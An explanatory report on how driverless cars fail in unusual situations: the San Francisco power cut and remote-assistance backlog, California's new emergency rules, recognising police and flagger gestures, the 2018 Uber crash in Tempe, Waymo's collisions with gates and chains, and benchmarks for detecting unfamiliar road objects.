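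William Riggs, who later criticised automated vehicles over the freeway closures, defended the cars after the power cut. He told the Chronicle that they could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them cross without the extra human check. He may be right, given how many dark signals they did cross, but that depends on how often agents told a car to wait when it asked to cross. If agents nearly always approved, the check added delay and little safety, but if they refused even one request in a hundred, it may have prevented some serious crashes. Waymo has not published that figure either, and agents' answers can be wrong, as one was in Austin three weeks later.

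Besides crossing or standing still, a car can get out of the way, as Aurora says its trucks do when a request goes unanswered. Pulling over after a set time would have kept some of Waymo's cars out of the junctions, though not those already boxed in by traffic. Waymo directed its fleet to pull over and park only after the backlog had formed.

### Changes at Waymo

Waymo's main change reduces the number of requests by letting its staff mark a region as having a blackout. Cars in that region are then more likely to treat a signal that looks dark as actually dark. A second change alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner. At the March hearing, the company also described more training for its hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

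These measures fit the cause that Waymo gave. In the invented queue, a moderate fall in the share of cars that ask for remote help can prevent a backlog altogether. Marking a region as without power carries a risk at its edges, where some lights may still be working, and when the power returns, so a car there still has to look for lit signals and obey them. Waymo has not published results from a later power cut of similar size, so there is little public evidence that the measures work.

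### New rules in California

Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's current rulemaking needed to address. San Francisco disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans, tested in exercises with the city. It also wanted the number, length and location of stoppages made public. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported on 9 January that Waymo had withheld even the total. Waymo disclosed it voluntarily three weeks later.

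The California DMV acted first, adopting the rules described in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) on 28 April. The rules require companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also electronically close an area to driverless cars, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

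The 30-second rule addresses the hotline failure directly. The two-minute rule would have helped less in December, because a car waiting for permission to cross a dark junction can't leave when ordered to if its way out leads through that junction. Two other provisions are more relevant to many cars failing at once. Companies must now report when their vehicles become immobilised, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it.

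Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff, Axios reported in March (*Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

The CPUC has moved more slowly. San Diego's transit agency cited the power cut when it opposed Waymo's planned expansion into more of California, arguing that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. In May, CPUC staff asked Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions. They found the answer responsive and approved the expansion on 14 August, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). They wrote that San Diego's objection fell outside the review because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars can drive safely on public roads. In September, Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) proposed new CPUC rules on matters such as permits, airports and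 purpose-built vehicles. It has no section on power cuts or stalled cars, but it would keep the proceeding open.

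## Police officers, firefighters and flaggers who direct traffic

When a junction's traffic lights fail, the city may send a police officer to direct traffic by hand. The officer's signals override every sign, lane line and light, even if the lights come back on and show red. Firefighters at an emergency scene and flaggers, who control traffic at roadworks, also direct drivers in ways that no map shows.

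Some of these directions are standardized. An American flagger usually holds a paddle that reads STOP on one side and SLOW on the other, and the federal manual on traffic signs prescribes how to use it. Hand gestures are less uniform. An officer at a crash may point, beckon, whistle, swing a flashlight or shout, and drivers work out what she wants mostly from the scene around her.

### A crash scene in the rain

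Suppose a crash has blocked half of a wide junction on a wet evening. A driverless car arrives in the one lane still open and stops at a red light. A police officer in a yellow rain jacket stands between a fire engine and the wrecked cars. She holds up one palm to the oncoming traffic and beckons the driverless car forward with her other hand. A human driver would roll past her through the red light, but the car has to get five things right to do the same.

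The car must first detect the woman directing traffic, but the fire engine hides half of her body and its flashing lights dazzle the cameras. Even if it detects her, it may classify her only as a pedestrian in the road, and it will then wait for her to leave.

Next, the car must judge whether she has authority. The rain jacket covers her badge, and the tow-truck driver a few metres away wears the same colour. If he beckons, he may only want the car out of his way.

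The car must also interpret hand gestures. A raised palm and a beckoning hand differ mainly in how they move, so they can look alike in a single camera frame. An officer can also make both gestures at once.

A driverless car must also work out whom each gesture is for. Suppose an officer raises a palm to stop oncoming traffic and beckons the driverless car forward. If the driverless car responds to the palm, it stays put and blocks the lane. If an oncoming car responds to the beckoning, the two may collide. Human drivers can usually tell whom a gesture is for from the direction of the officer's face and body.

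Finally, the car has to give the officer's gesture priority over the traffic light. A car could recognize an officer's signal to go correctly and still not move, because its planning system gives the red light priority. Waymo's 2025 school bus defect came from a similar error in priorities, although in that case the car moved when it should have waited.

If a car made each of the five judgements correctly 97% of the time, it would handle about 86% of such scenes (0.97⁵), assuming the errors were independent. Real errors tend to occur together, since glare that hides an officer also hides her hands. The overall figure would therefore be somewhat higher than 86%, with failures concentrated at night and in bad weather, when crashes are also more likely.

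A car that stops for someone with no right to stop it loses a little time, but a car that runs a red light because a stranger waved may kill somebody. A sensibly designed car would therefore stop for a raised palm from almost anyone, but go on a beckoning hand only if there is good reason to trust the person and the way is clear. The drawback is that any prankster could stop the car.

### Software that reads gestures

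Most gesture-recognition software works in two stages. The first finds the body's joints in each camera frame and connects them into a stick figure. The second follows the stick figure over time and names the gesture. Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues (2020) published a dataset for the second stage in *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles*. The dataset contains 250 recordings of actors, each 16 to 90 seconds long. The software must name the gesture at every moment, which is realistic because officers move from one signal to the next without a pause.

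Such software does fairly well on standard gestures. He, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reported in *Visual Recognition of Traffic Police Gestures with Convolutional Pose Machine and Handcrafted Features* an accuracy of about 91% on the eight signals that Chinese traffic police use. National rules define all eight, so the test, like the German sign benchmark, has a short list of classes, each with a prescribed form. It leaves out most of the crash scene, because the software does not have to decide whether the person is an officer, whom she is addressing, or whether her signal outranks a traffic light.

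A score also depends on how researchers divide their recordings between training and testing. If the same actor appears in both, software can succeed by learning how that person moves, which is another form of shortcut learning. Wiederer and colleagues therefore included tests on actors and camera angles that were absent from training. Those tests are closer to real driving, because the officer a car encounters will rarely have appeared in its training recordings.

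Informal gestures are much harder. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) tested general vision-language models, with no special training for the task, on acted and real traffic gestures such as signals to stop, reverse or hail a ride. The models scored roughly 0.14 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while descriptions written by human experts scored about 0.70.

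Comparing those scores with the 91% for Chinese police signals doesn't show how much accuracy drops on non-standard gestures, because the models, videos and scoring all differ. The models are also at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. But in 2025, a general model that could describe a photograph fluently could still fail to tell "stop" from "come here".

People who direct traffic are so rare that even excellent recognition software would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a car passes 20,000 pedestrians for every person directing traffic, and its software detects 99% of the people directing traffic but also mistakes one in 1,000 of the pedestrians for them. For each real officer or flagger, the software then raises about 20 false alarms, from people hailing a taxi, greeting a friend or stretching. The car can rule out most of these only by looking for other evidence, such as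 a fire engine, a row of cones or a dark traffic light, so it needs to understand the scene to interpret the gesture.

### The record on public roads

In the best-known success, a Waymo car followed a police officer's hand signals at a junction in Tempe, Arizona, where the traffic lights were out. Waymo published a video of the drive in early 2019. The video is good evidence that the task was already possible then, but it shows little about how reliably the cars could do it, since a company chooses which drives to publish.

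Other successes are rarely recorded, because an officer who waves a car through has no reason to write a report. The public record therefore consists almost entirely of failures. Nobody has published how many times people have directed driverless cars, so no company's success rate can be calculated.

San Francisco's firefighters began to report problems in 2022, when Waymo and Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, were expanding there. In April of that year, a Cruise car stopped in the path of a fire engine that was heading to a fire and trying to get around a rubbish truck. The city's transport agencies told state regulators that in January 2023 another Cruise car drove towards hoses that firefighters were using, and that they could stop it only by smashing its front window. By August 2023, the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, put the number of incidents that year at 55. Her figure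 covers both companies and includes cars that were merely in the way as well as cars that misunderstood firefighters.

A California State Assembly document quotes an account of driverless cars that stopped unexpectedly in San Francisco's traffic lanes, sometimes for hours. According to the account, the reported stops are probably a fraction of the total, because most reports came from late at night, when few people were on the streets to notice, and because many people would not think to call 911 about a stationary car.

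More recent failures mostly involve Waymo, which now has by far the largest fleet. A widely shared video from late 2025 showed a Waymo car with passengers inside turning through a police stop in Los Angeles, close to a suspect lying on the ground. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance after a shooting in Austin in March 2026. It also repeats Austin officials' complaints, first reported by Wired, that the cars miss hand signals and freeze. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* mentions that a Nashville officer moved a Waymo car that was blocking traffic.

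The Austin complaint is the most relevant of these because it concerns gestures directly. A car that freezes in front of an officer looks the same to her whether it has failed at any one of the five judgements or has interpreted her gesture correctly and is waiting for a remote assistant to confirm.

On 8 July 2026, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to every developer of driverless cars about what he called a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. The letter, NHTSA (2026), describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. Morrison rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and told the companies to concentrate their resources on the problem immediately. He announced meetings with them, to be held by the end of the month.

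Morrison gave no number of incidents and named no company, so it is unclear from the letter whether the problem was growing faster than the fleets. His list also does not include hand signals, and a car could respond to most of the items on it without understanding gestures. A driver who sees smoke, flares and a fire engine knows to keep away before anyone raises a hand. Better gesture recognition would therefore have prevented only some of these incidents.

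The problem continued into the autumn. In November, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, partly because of the car that had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280. The officers were directing traffic by driving slowly in front of it. On 19 November, Waymo issued a safety recall over manual traffic control alongside its new recall for closed freeway lanes, Rivers and The Straits Times reported. A safety recall is a company's formal acknowledgement of a defect, so this one is better evidence of a weakness than any single video. It also suggests that the success in Tempe did not carry over to every kind of human direction.

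### Brooks's essay and an engineer's reply

In 2017, when carmakers were promising driverless taxis by 2020, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* that ordinary streets would delay them for much longer. Most of his examples came from his own neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One morning he drove to the end of his one-way street and found that roadworks had closed the only road he could legally turn into. His only legal option was to stop there indefinitely, so he drove the wrong way down a one-way street, as any sensible driver would have done.

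He argues that driving sometimes requires breaking a posted rule, often because a person tells the driver to. Police officers wave cars through red lights, or send them onto the pavement to get around an obstacle, and expect drivers to obey. In his view, a car therefore has to understand people as well as rules. It also has to judge whether a person is acting "with authority, with politeness, or with malice", because it should obey an officer, a school crossing guard or a road worker, but not a delivery driver who wants it to stop hooting at his van.

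Brooks also imagined a line of empty cars stuck at a blocked junction. An officer can clear a line of human drivers in seconds by pointing out who goes first, who goes second and who waits. He doubted that any neural network of the time could follow such a long and varied series of gestures. He asked whether police would have to learn a new sign language for driverless cars, or whether authorities would need to set up a special communication system, with the training and legislation this would require.

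Brooks described a milder version of the problem in an earlier essay about pedestrians. He observed that people on foot often nod or wave to let a waiting driver go first, and repeat the signal if the driver does not react. A car that can neither understand the wave nor answer it will wait too long, annoy the drivers behind it and lose the goodwill of the polite pedestrians.

An engineer who signed himself Brad, commenting on the essay on edge cases, thought Brooks had made the common error of assuming that a difficult situation on the road will take decades to solve. He wrote that developers already knew about every case on the list and could recreate each one in a simulator and test their software on thousands of variants. He said a car could also avoid troublesome streets and, in the remaining cases, call a control centre, where a person would look through its cameras and decide what to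 do.

On this view, a car only needs to detect that something unusual is happening, stop safely and ask for help. That is much easier than understanding the officer in the rain jacket, and it is close to what Waymo and its competitors went on to build. Brad also reasonably pointed out that human drivers often get strange situations wrong and are allowed on the road anyway.

Brooks answered that the two of them hardly disagreed, since he too expected engineers to solve these problems eventually. His argument was about how long it would take, and the developers he spoke to every week agreed that rare situations would take a long time to solve. He added that a driverless car that avoided difficult streets would have to avoid his neighbourhood altogether.

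Both have been partly right. Brooks was right that the promises for 2020 were unrealistic, but he was too pessimistic in suspecting that a car would need to be as intelligent as a human before companies could deploy it. Less than nine years after he wrote, Waymo's fleet was driving millions of miles a week without anything like human intelligence. But in 2026, police, firefighters and regulators were still complaining about several of the difficulties he had listed.

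Brad's reply explains how the fleets could grow so large before their software handled such scenes reliably. But his explanation depends on three conditions, and each has failed in at least one recorded case.

For remote help to work, the car has to detect that it needs it. The Cruise car that drove towards the fire hoses did not stop until firefighters broke its window, so a control centre was of little use to them. A person also has to be free to answer, which was not the case during San Francisco's power cut. The answer has to be right too, and in Austin a wrong "No" sent a Waymo car past a school bus. The quality of the answers may also differ between companies, as Markey (2026) found after his inquiry that their standards and qualifications for remote assistants "vary widely".

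Remote help is too slow for some signals. A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 11 metres a second, so if an officer steps out 40 metres ahead and raises her palm, the car reaches her in under four seconds. Nobody in a distant office can study the scene and answer in that time, so the car has to recognise the signal to stop by itself. Once it has stopped, it can ask a human whether the officer is now waving it on. A signal to stop is also easier to obey safely than a signal to go, because it does not matter much who is making it.

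His confidence that cases could be listed beforehand now seems less justified. Developers surely knew in 2017 that police officers direct traffic, as he said, and a Waymo video from two years later supports this. But developers can know about a type of situation without being able to handle its many variations, and a simulator can test only the gestures that somebody thought to program.

### California's rules since July 2026

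California has since created much of the communication system that Brooks asked about. The governor signed AB 1777 on 27 September 2024, according to the Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting (2024), who wrote the bill. Its part about emergencies became section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code and took effect on 1 July 2026. The text on FindLaw requires companies that run cars without a human on board to offer emergency officials several ways to control the cars.

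| What the company must provide | Time limit | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| A telephone line for emergency officials | A person answers within 30 seconds | A remote worker, who can stop the car or make it move as directed |
| A two-way voice link in each car | The official reaches a person within 30 seconds | A remote worker, with the same powers |
| Access to the car's override system, if it has one | None | The police officer or firefighter, who moves or immobilises the car |
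| A response to an order to keep out of an area | The company instructs its fleet within two minutes | The company, which directs the cars to leave or avoid the area |

An official gives the instruction in words or, with the override system, takes control of the car in person. A car that cannot read an officer's gestures might still satisfy all of these duties, because reading gestures does not satisfy any of them. In the crash scene, the officer could walk to the car, press a button and tell a remote worker to send it through the junction. That would work, but it might take her a minute, compared with about a second for a wave, and nobody would be directing the other traffic during that time.

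Police officers, firefighters and dispatchers can all order driverless cars to keep out of an area, which they may identify by an address, a junction or coordinates. The California DMV wrote in its announcement of the rules that any car already inside the area must leave. However, the statute sets a deadline only for the company to issue the instruction, not for the cars to get out. The DMV explained in its statement of reasons that it had changed its own definition to match the statute after commenters objected that the draft went further than the law. A car trapped behind a fire hose could therefore stay where it was even if its owner had complied fully.

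Hand signals come under a more general duty in California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the regulation that governs commercial services. A company must certify that its automated driving system is designed to comply with the Vehicle Code, which requires drivers to follow the signals of a uniformed officer and the instructions of a flagger at roadworks. The company is in effect promising that its cars will follow them too, but the regulation sets no separate test of whether they can. The regulation does allow a car to depart from the code when necessary for safety, which partly answers Brooks's question of whether a driverless car may ever break the law.

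The rules for heavy trucks are more explicit, but they also place the duty on a person rather than the software. If a driverless truck has to leave its approved route, its remote assistant or remote driver must follow directions from first responders and traffic control staff.

California also requires companies to write a plan that explains how to deal with their vehicles in an emergency, including how to remove one from the road, and to support training for first responders, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute led a project that produced a guide for first responders and another to help them recognise automated vehicles. Such training is useful, but it shifts part of the work from the car to the officer, who may have to remember a different procedure for each company.

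Since 1 July, police in California have also been able to issue a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, which would include ignoring an officer's signal. Previously they had no driver to ticket. The officer can leave the notice where the car's registration papers are kept or send it afterwards. Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the company must pass the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. A company that fails to do so can lose its permit.

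The notice carries no fine, as Wheelfront points out, so it is weaker than the ticket a human driver would get. It is useful mainly because the DMV can ask the company for video and sensor data from the incident, which could show whether the car missed the officer, misread her signals or was waiting for an answer from a remote assistant. But the notices will undercount failures at the worst scenes, where an officer looking after injured people has little time to fill in a form.

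## Objects the perception system was never trained on

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her consistently. The car's data log shows how a system can detect an object in good time and still fail because the object does not fit its list of classes. The system was a prototype with a safety driver at the wheel, so the crash is poor evidence of how today's robotaxis perform.

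### The Tempe crash

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. She looked down towards her phone six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. An attentive driver would probably have had time to react. The board also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture and, among other factors, the pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk.

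The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. In the last six seconds it labelled the woman as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, by turns | Next lane and standing still, by turns |
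| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changing labels did so much harm because the forecasts depended on them. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving towards the car's lane. It then predicted her path from the typical goal of the new class. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary because that class had no goal.

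Uber's software had a category for pedestrians, but it did not expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk to have the goal of crossing the road. It could have predicted the woman's crossing from her measured speed only if it had labelled her a pedestrian and kept that label for a while. Other Uber safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, so the design failed to account for a common situation.

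By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from about 45 mph within the braking limits Uber had set. It came within that distance a little over two seconds before the impact. That was more than three seconds after the first detection, and a correct forecast during that time could have prevented the crash.

The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for even the hardest braking Uber allowed to prevent a collision. First, the system waited one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. It then sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard when that could only make a crash less severe.

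Uber later removed the pause, made the software keep each object's history when its label changed, and had it consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere. In the company's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that the changes fixed this case, but the engineers knew the case in advance, so it is much weaker evidence that the software would handle other unfamiliar objects.

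A car that can label an object "unknown" can still be unsafe if it wrongly predicts how the object will move. Uber's car repeatedly labelled something "unknown" and each time predicted that it would stay where it was.

### Gates and chains

Waymo's cars have had trouble with much plainer objects. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into reports that included collisions with gates and chains. A year later Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone.

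The filing does not explain why the ADS had difficulty with these objects. It attributes the collisions to how the ADS detected the object "or" how it responded, and the field for the cause is marked "not reported", so either the detection or the response may have failed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) says that several of the incidents under investigation, which also included collisions with parked vehicles, involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

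The chains may have been too thin for the sensors to detect reliably. If a lidar's scan lines are 0.2 degrees apart, the gap between them at 30 metres is about 10 centimetres, so a taut chain 2 centimetres thick can hang between two lines and return nothing. A sagging chain crosses a few lines but returns only a handful of points, with empty air above and below. In a camera image, a chain is a thin streak against a busy background.

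A gate is easier to detect, but it can be open or closed. If it was open when the mapping car passed, the map shows a clear driveway. A closed gate also means the owner wants cars to stay out, and NHTSA counts gates and chains that control traffic on private property as traffic control devices. A car that detected only an obstacle might look for a way around it.

Waymo released the repaired software on 7 November 2024 and had installed it on the whole fleet by 26 December. The company claims that the repair "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. The last of the 16 took place on 11 December, during the rollout, so that car may have had either version. In July 2025, a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a car park, then crept forward and touched it, according to a crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The car had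 apparently detected the arm, since it stopped. This suggests that detection was not the only problem, though one touch at 2 mph does not show that the repair failed.

NHTSA closed the investigation that month, after 14 months and 22 incidents, as Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025) reports.

### Why a classifier has to choose

The usual classifier has no way to answer "none of these". For each class on its list, it computes a score from the image, then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

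probability of class k = e^(score of k) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

The probabilities always add up to 1, even when an object fits none of the network's classes. Suppose a network is trained to recognize only cars, people and road, and a clear picture of a car scores 4 for car, 1 for person and 0 for road. The formula that converts scores into probabilities gives a 94% probability of a car. Now suppose a fallen wardrobe resembles none of the three and scores −6, −9 and −10. The probability of a car is again 94%, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. The probability therefore doesn't show that the network had almost no evidence for any class.

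Perception networks can mislabel objects they were never trained on. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a street scene in which a leading network of the time labelled a tiger "person" with high confidence. That mistake might do little harm, since a car should stop for either. Labelling a grey mattress as road would be worse.

Blum and colleagues tried adding a class for unknown objects. The network has to learn this class from examples, and examples of some strange objects do not cover all the others. A network trained to label sofas and sheep as "unknown" may still assign a wardrobe to one of the familiar classes.

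### Anomaly scores

Out-of-distribution detection usually starts from a number that measures how badly something fits the training data. The simplest such number uses the classifier's own doubt:

anomaly score = 1 − highest class probability

*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) scores every pixel by subtracting the probability of the network's best guess from 1. A pixel that the network labels as road with 97% probability scores 0.03, while one whose best guess has only a 40% probability scores 0.60. Engineers set a threshold, and the system flags every pixel that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more unknown objects but raises more false alarms.

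The score fails whenever the network is confidently wrong. The tiger would get a low score, and so would the wardrobe in the example above. Mu and colleagues therefore use the score only as a hint. Their system marks as suspicious every image patch that scores above a low threshold of 0.1, and an extra part of the network then examines those patches more closely.

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes several other ways to detect unfamiliar objects. Some methods measure how far the network's internal description of a pixel lies from its descriptions of pixels in the training data. Others have a second network redraw the scene and compare the copy with the original, because it should redraw a familiar road well but an unfamiliar object, such as a wardrobe, badly. A third approach trains the network on street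 pictures with foreign objects pasted in.

Training on pasted objects can lead to shortcut learning. A sheep cut from another photograph differs from the street in lighting and texture, so a network can learn to flag odd textures without learning what belongs on a road. It may then ignore a traffic cone or a rubbish bin in the driving lane, because both look normal. Mu and colleagues addressed this by taking objects from the street pictures themselves and moving them onto the road. Adding about 6,000 such pictures to the training data raised their score on one benchmark modestly, from 92.1% to 94.1%. The finished system still gave false alarms for a carriage and some distant mountains.

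### Obstacles without names

A driverless car can avoid hitting a wardrobe without recognizing it as one. Lidar registers anything that reflects its pulses, and many driving systems use this to detect obstacles of any class.

An occupancy grid is one common way to store the result. The software divides the space around the car into small cells and stores the probability that each one contains something solid. A pulse that comes back from a cell raises its probability, and a pulse that passes through lowers it. In an invented example, a cell starts at even odds and each returning pulse multiplies the odds by 2.3. After four returns the odds are about 28 to 1, or a 97% probability that the cell is full. The planner can then treat the cell as blocked.

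The same arithmetic shows why the grid can miss a chain. Suppose one pulse hits the chain and three others pass above and below it through the same cell, and each of those three multiplies the odds by two-thirds. The odds that the cell is full end at about 0.7 to 1, a probability of 41%, so the grid marks the cell as more likely empty. Smaller cells help, but they take more computing power and each receives fewer pulses.

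Detecting obstacles by their geometry has other limits. A plank lying flat barely rises above the road, so it is easy to miss. Steam and drifting leaves reflect lidar pulses even though a car can drive through them, while calm water may return almost none. An occupancy grid also does not distinguish a boulder from an inflated plastic bag of the same size. If the car brakes hard for both, it risks being hit from behind.

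A single snapshot of an occupancy grid does not show what will move either. In Tempe, lidar detected an object 5.2 seconds before the impact without identifying it, as geometric detection should, but the system then failed to predict the object's path. A system can estimate an unidentified object's speed by following its occupied cells from one scan to the next. Geometric detection works best as a safeguard alongside the classifier, so that a car avoids solid objects even when it misclassifies them.

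### Models trained on images and text

A model trained on captioned pictures can recognise things that no engineer put on a list of road objects. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, measures how well a picture matches a written description. An engineer can add mattresses to its classes by typing "a mattress on the road", without collecting new photographs.

Yan and Elger use CLIP to look for unfamiliar objects on the road. Their software finds the outline of the road and looks inside it for gaps that the ordinary network has not labelled as road. It cuts out each gap and has CLIP compare it with 19 descriptions of familiar things, such as a car or a person. If any description gets a probability above 80%, the software treats the gap as a familiar object. Otherwise, it marks the gap as an anomaly.

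This reduces the forced-choice problem but does not eliminate it. CLIP also converts its scores into probabilities with softmax, so if it compares a mattress with only 19 familiar things, it could still label the mattress a "truck" with high confidence. Yan and Elger allow for broader descriptions, such as "an unexpected object on the road", but these are optional, and someone still has to write them.

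Newer vision-language models can describe an image without a fixed list of objects. They could identify whether the thing ahead is a bag or a boulder, which neither an anomaly score nor a grid can do. However, they are slower, and a fluent description can be wrong. It therefore makes sense to let geometry trigger the first response and use the language model to refine it if there is time.

### The road-anomaly benchmarks

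To measure progress in detecting unknown objects, researchers use street images in which every pixel of those objects is labeled. Most of the tested networks were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes with 19 classes, so "unknown" in practice means anything outside those 19.

Fishyscapes, a set of test pictures that Blum and colleagues introduced in 2019, has three parts. In the first, they pasted animals, furniture and other objects into Cityscapes pictures. The second was meant to change every three months, with new objects from the internet, so that nobody could tune a method to a fixed set. The third, Lost & Found, has photographs of real objects, most of them very small, on real roads. Blum and colleagues kept most of the test pictures hidden.

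*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with two tracks. The first has 100 pictures with 26 types of unfamiliar object anywhere in the scene. The second has 327 pictures with 31 types of obstacle on the road, including some at night and in snow. This second track counts anything on the road as an obstacle, whether or not the network knows its class, which is closer to what a car needs.

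Both benchmarks use two main measures. The first is average precision, which summarises the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous over all possible thresholds. Higher is better, and random guessing scores about the same as the share of all pixels that are anomalous, which is 0.3% in Lost & Found. The second, for which lower is better, is the share of normal pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

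The early figures below come from Blum and colleagues and from Chan and colleagues, who used the simple score based on the highest class probability. The later figures come from Mu and colleagues' July 2026 comparison. Each cell gives average precision followed by the false-positive rate.

| Benchmark | Simple score, 2019 or 2021 | Strong result, 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes, pasted objects | 12.9%, 39.8% | 98.0%, 0.04% (LARAD) |
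| Fishyscapes, Lost & Found | 1.8%, 44.8% | 93.6%, 0.54% (PixOOD) |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 28.0%, 72.0% | 96.6%, 2.5% (LARAD) |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 15.7%, 16.6% | 94.5%, 0.05% (OoDDINO) |

The improvement is large, but no method is best on every test. LARAD, which relies on the layout of the scene, scores only 77.8% on the small, isolated objects of Lost & Found. MultiShiftSeg, from 2024, has an average precision of 95.3% on road obstacles, slightly higher than OoDDINO's.

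The Fishyscapes rows also exaggerate the progress. *OoDDINO* (2025) lists the same simple score at 40.3% on Lost & Found, where Blum and colleagues had measured 1.8%. The gap must come from a different underlying network, different test pictures or both, and several later papers use the small public set. The SegmentMeIfYouCan rows are more trustworthy because the benchmark's organisers keep the labels and grade the results themselves.

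Pixel scores also overstate how well the methods work, since one large object can outweigh many small ones. In 2021 the best method on the obstacle track had a false-positive rate of 0.8%. When Chan and colleagues counted whole obstacles at the benchmark's default threshold, it missed 136 of 388 and raised 151 false alarms, even under the most lenient rule for what counts as a match. Mask2Anomaly, a method from 2023, still shows a gap. Its average precision on that track is 93.3%, but its F1 score, which penalises both missed obstacles and false alarms, is 69.8 out of 100, according to *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026). That paper's own method, which aligns image features with text, reaches a similar level on whole obstacles, although it raised average precision on Lost & Found from 46.0% to 69.5%.

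Newer benchmarks are meant to cover a wider range of situations. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, includes Spotting the Unexpected, which moves the task from 2D images to 3D. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises older datasets for staying close to the tidy city streets of Cityscapes and introduces one with varied weather and more complicated scenes. It also notes that the original Lost & Found dataset counted children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes contains both.

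Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot certify a system as fit for real roads. A few hundred pictures cannot represent every kind of strange object, and the benchmark has no planner, so it does not test whether the car would brake.

### One real alarm in 5,300

Unknown objects, like people who direct traffic, are so rare that most of a detector's alarms would be false. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the frames that contain an unknown object and wrongly flags 5% of those that do not, and that one frame in 100,000 contains such an object. In 10 million frames:

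- 100 frames contain an unknown object, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 9,999,900 frames do not, and the detector flags about 500,000 of them.

Only 95 of roughly 500,100 alarms, or about one in 5,300, are real. A camera that takes ten pictures a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Passengers would not tolerate a car that braked for every alarm, and a remote assistant could not check them all.

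The benchmark results cannot replace the 5% in this calculation because they are measured per pixel, not per frame. OoDDINO's false-positive rate of 0.05% on the obstacle track amounts to an average of about 400 wrongly flagged pixels per image. These pixels could all be in a few images, or they could form a small false obstacle in every image. Even if the false-positive rate per frame were 0.05%, a hundredth of the 5% in the example, only about one alarm in 54 would be real.

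False alarms thus explain a good deal of how these systems behave. Uber's one-second pause was a crude answer to a real problem.

### More frames and a second sensor

A car can do much better by checking several frames before it reacts. Suppose it reacts only if the detector flags at least four of five frames, and suppose errors in different frames are independent. The chance of four or more false flags in a group of five is about 0.003%, while the chance of catching a real object rises to almost 98%. If one group in 100,000 contains an unknown object, about one alarm in four is now real.

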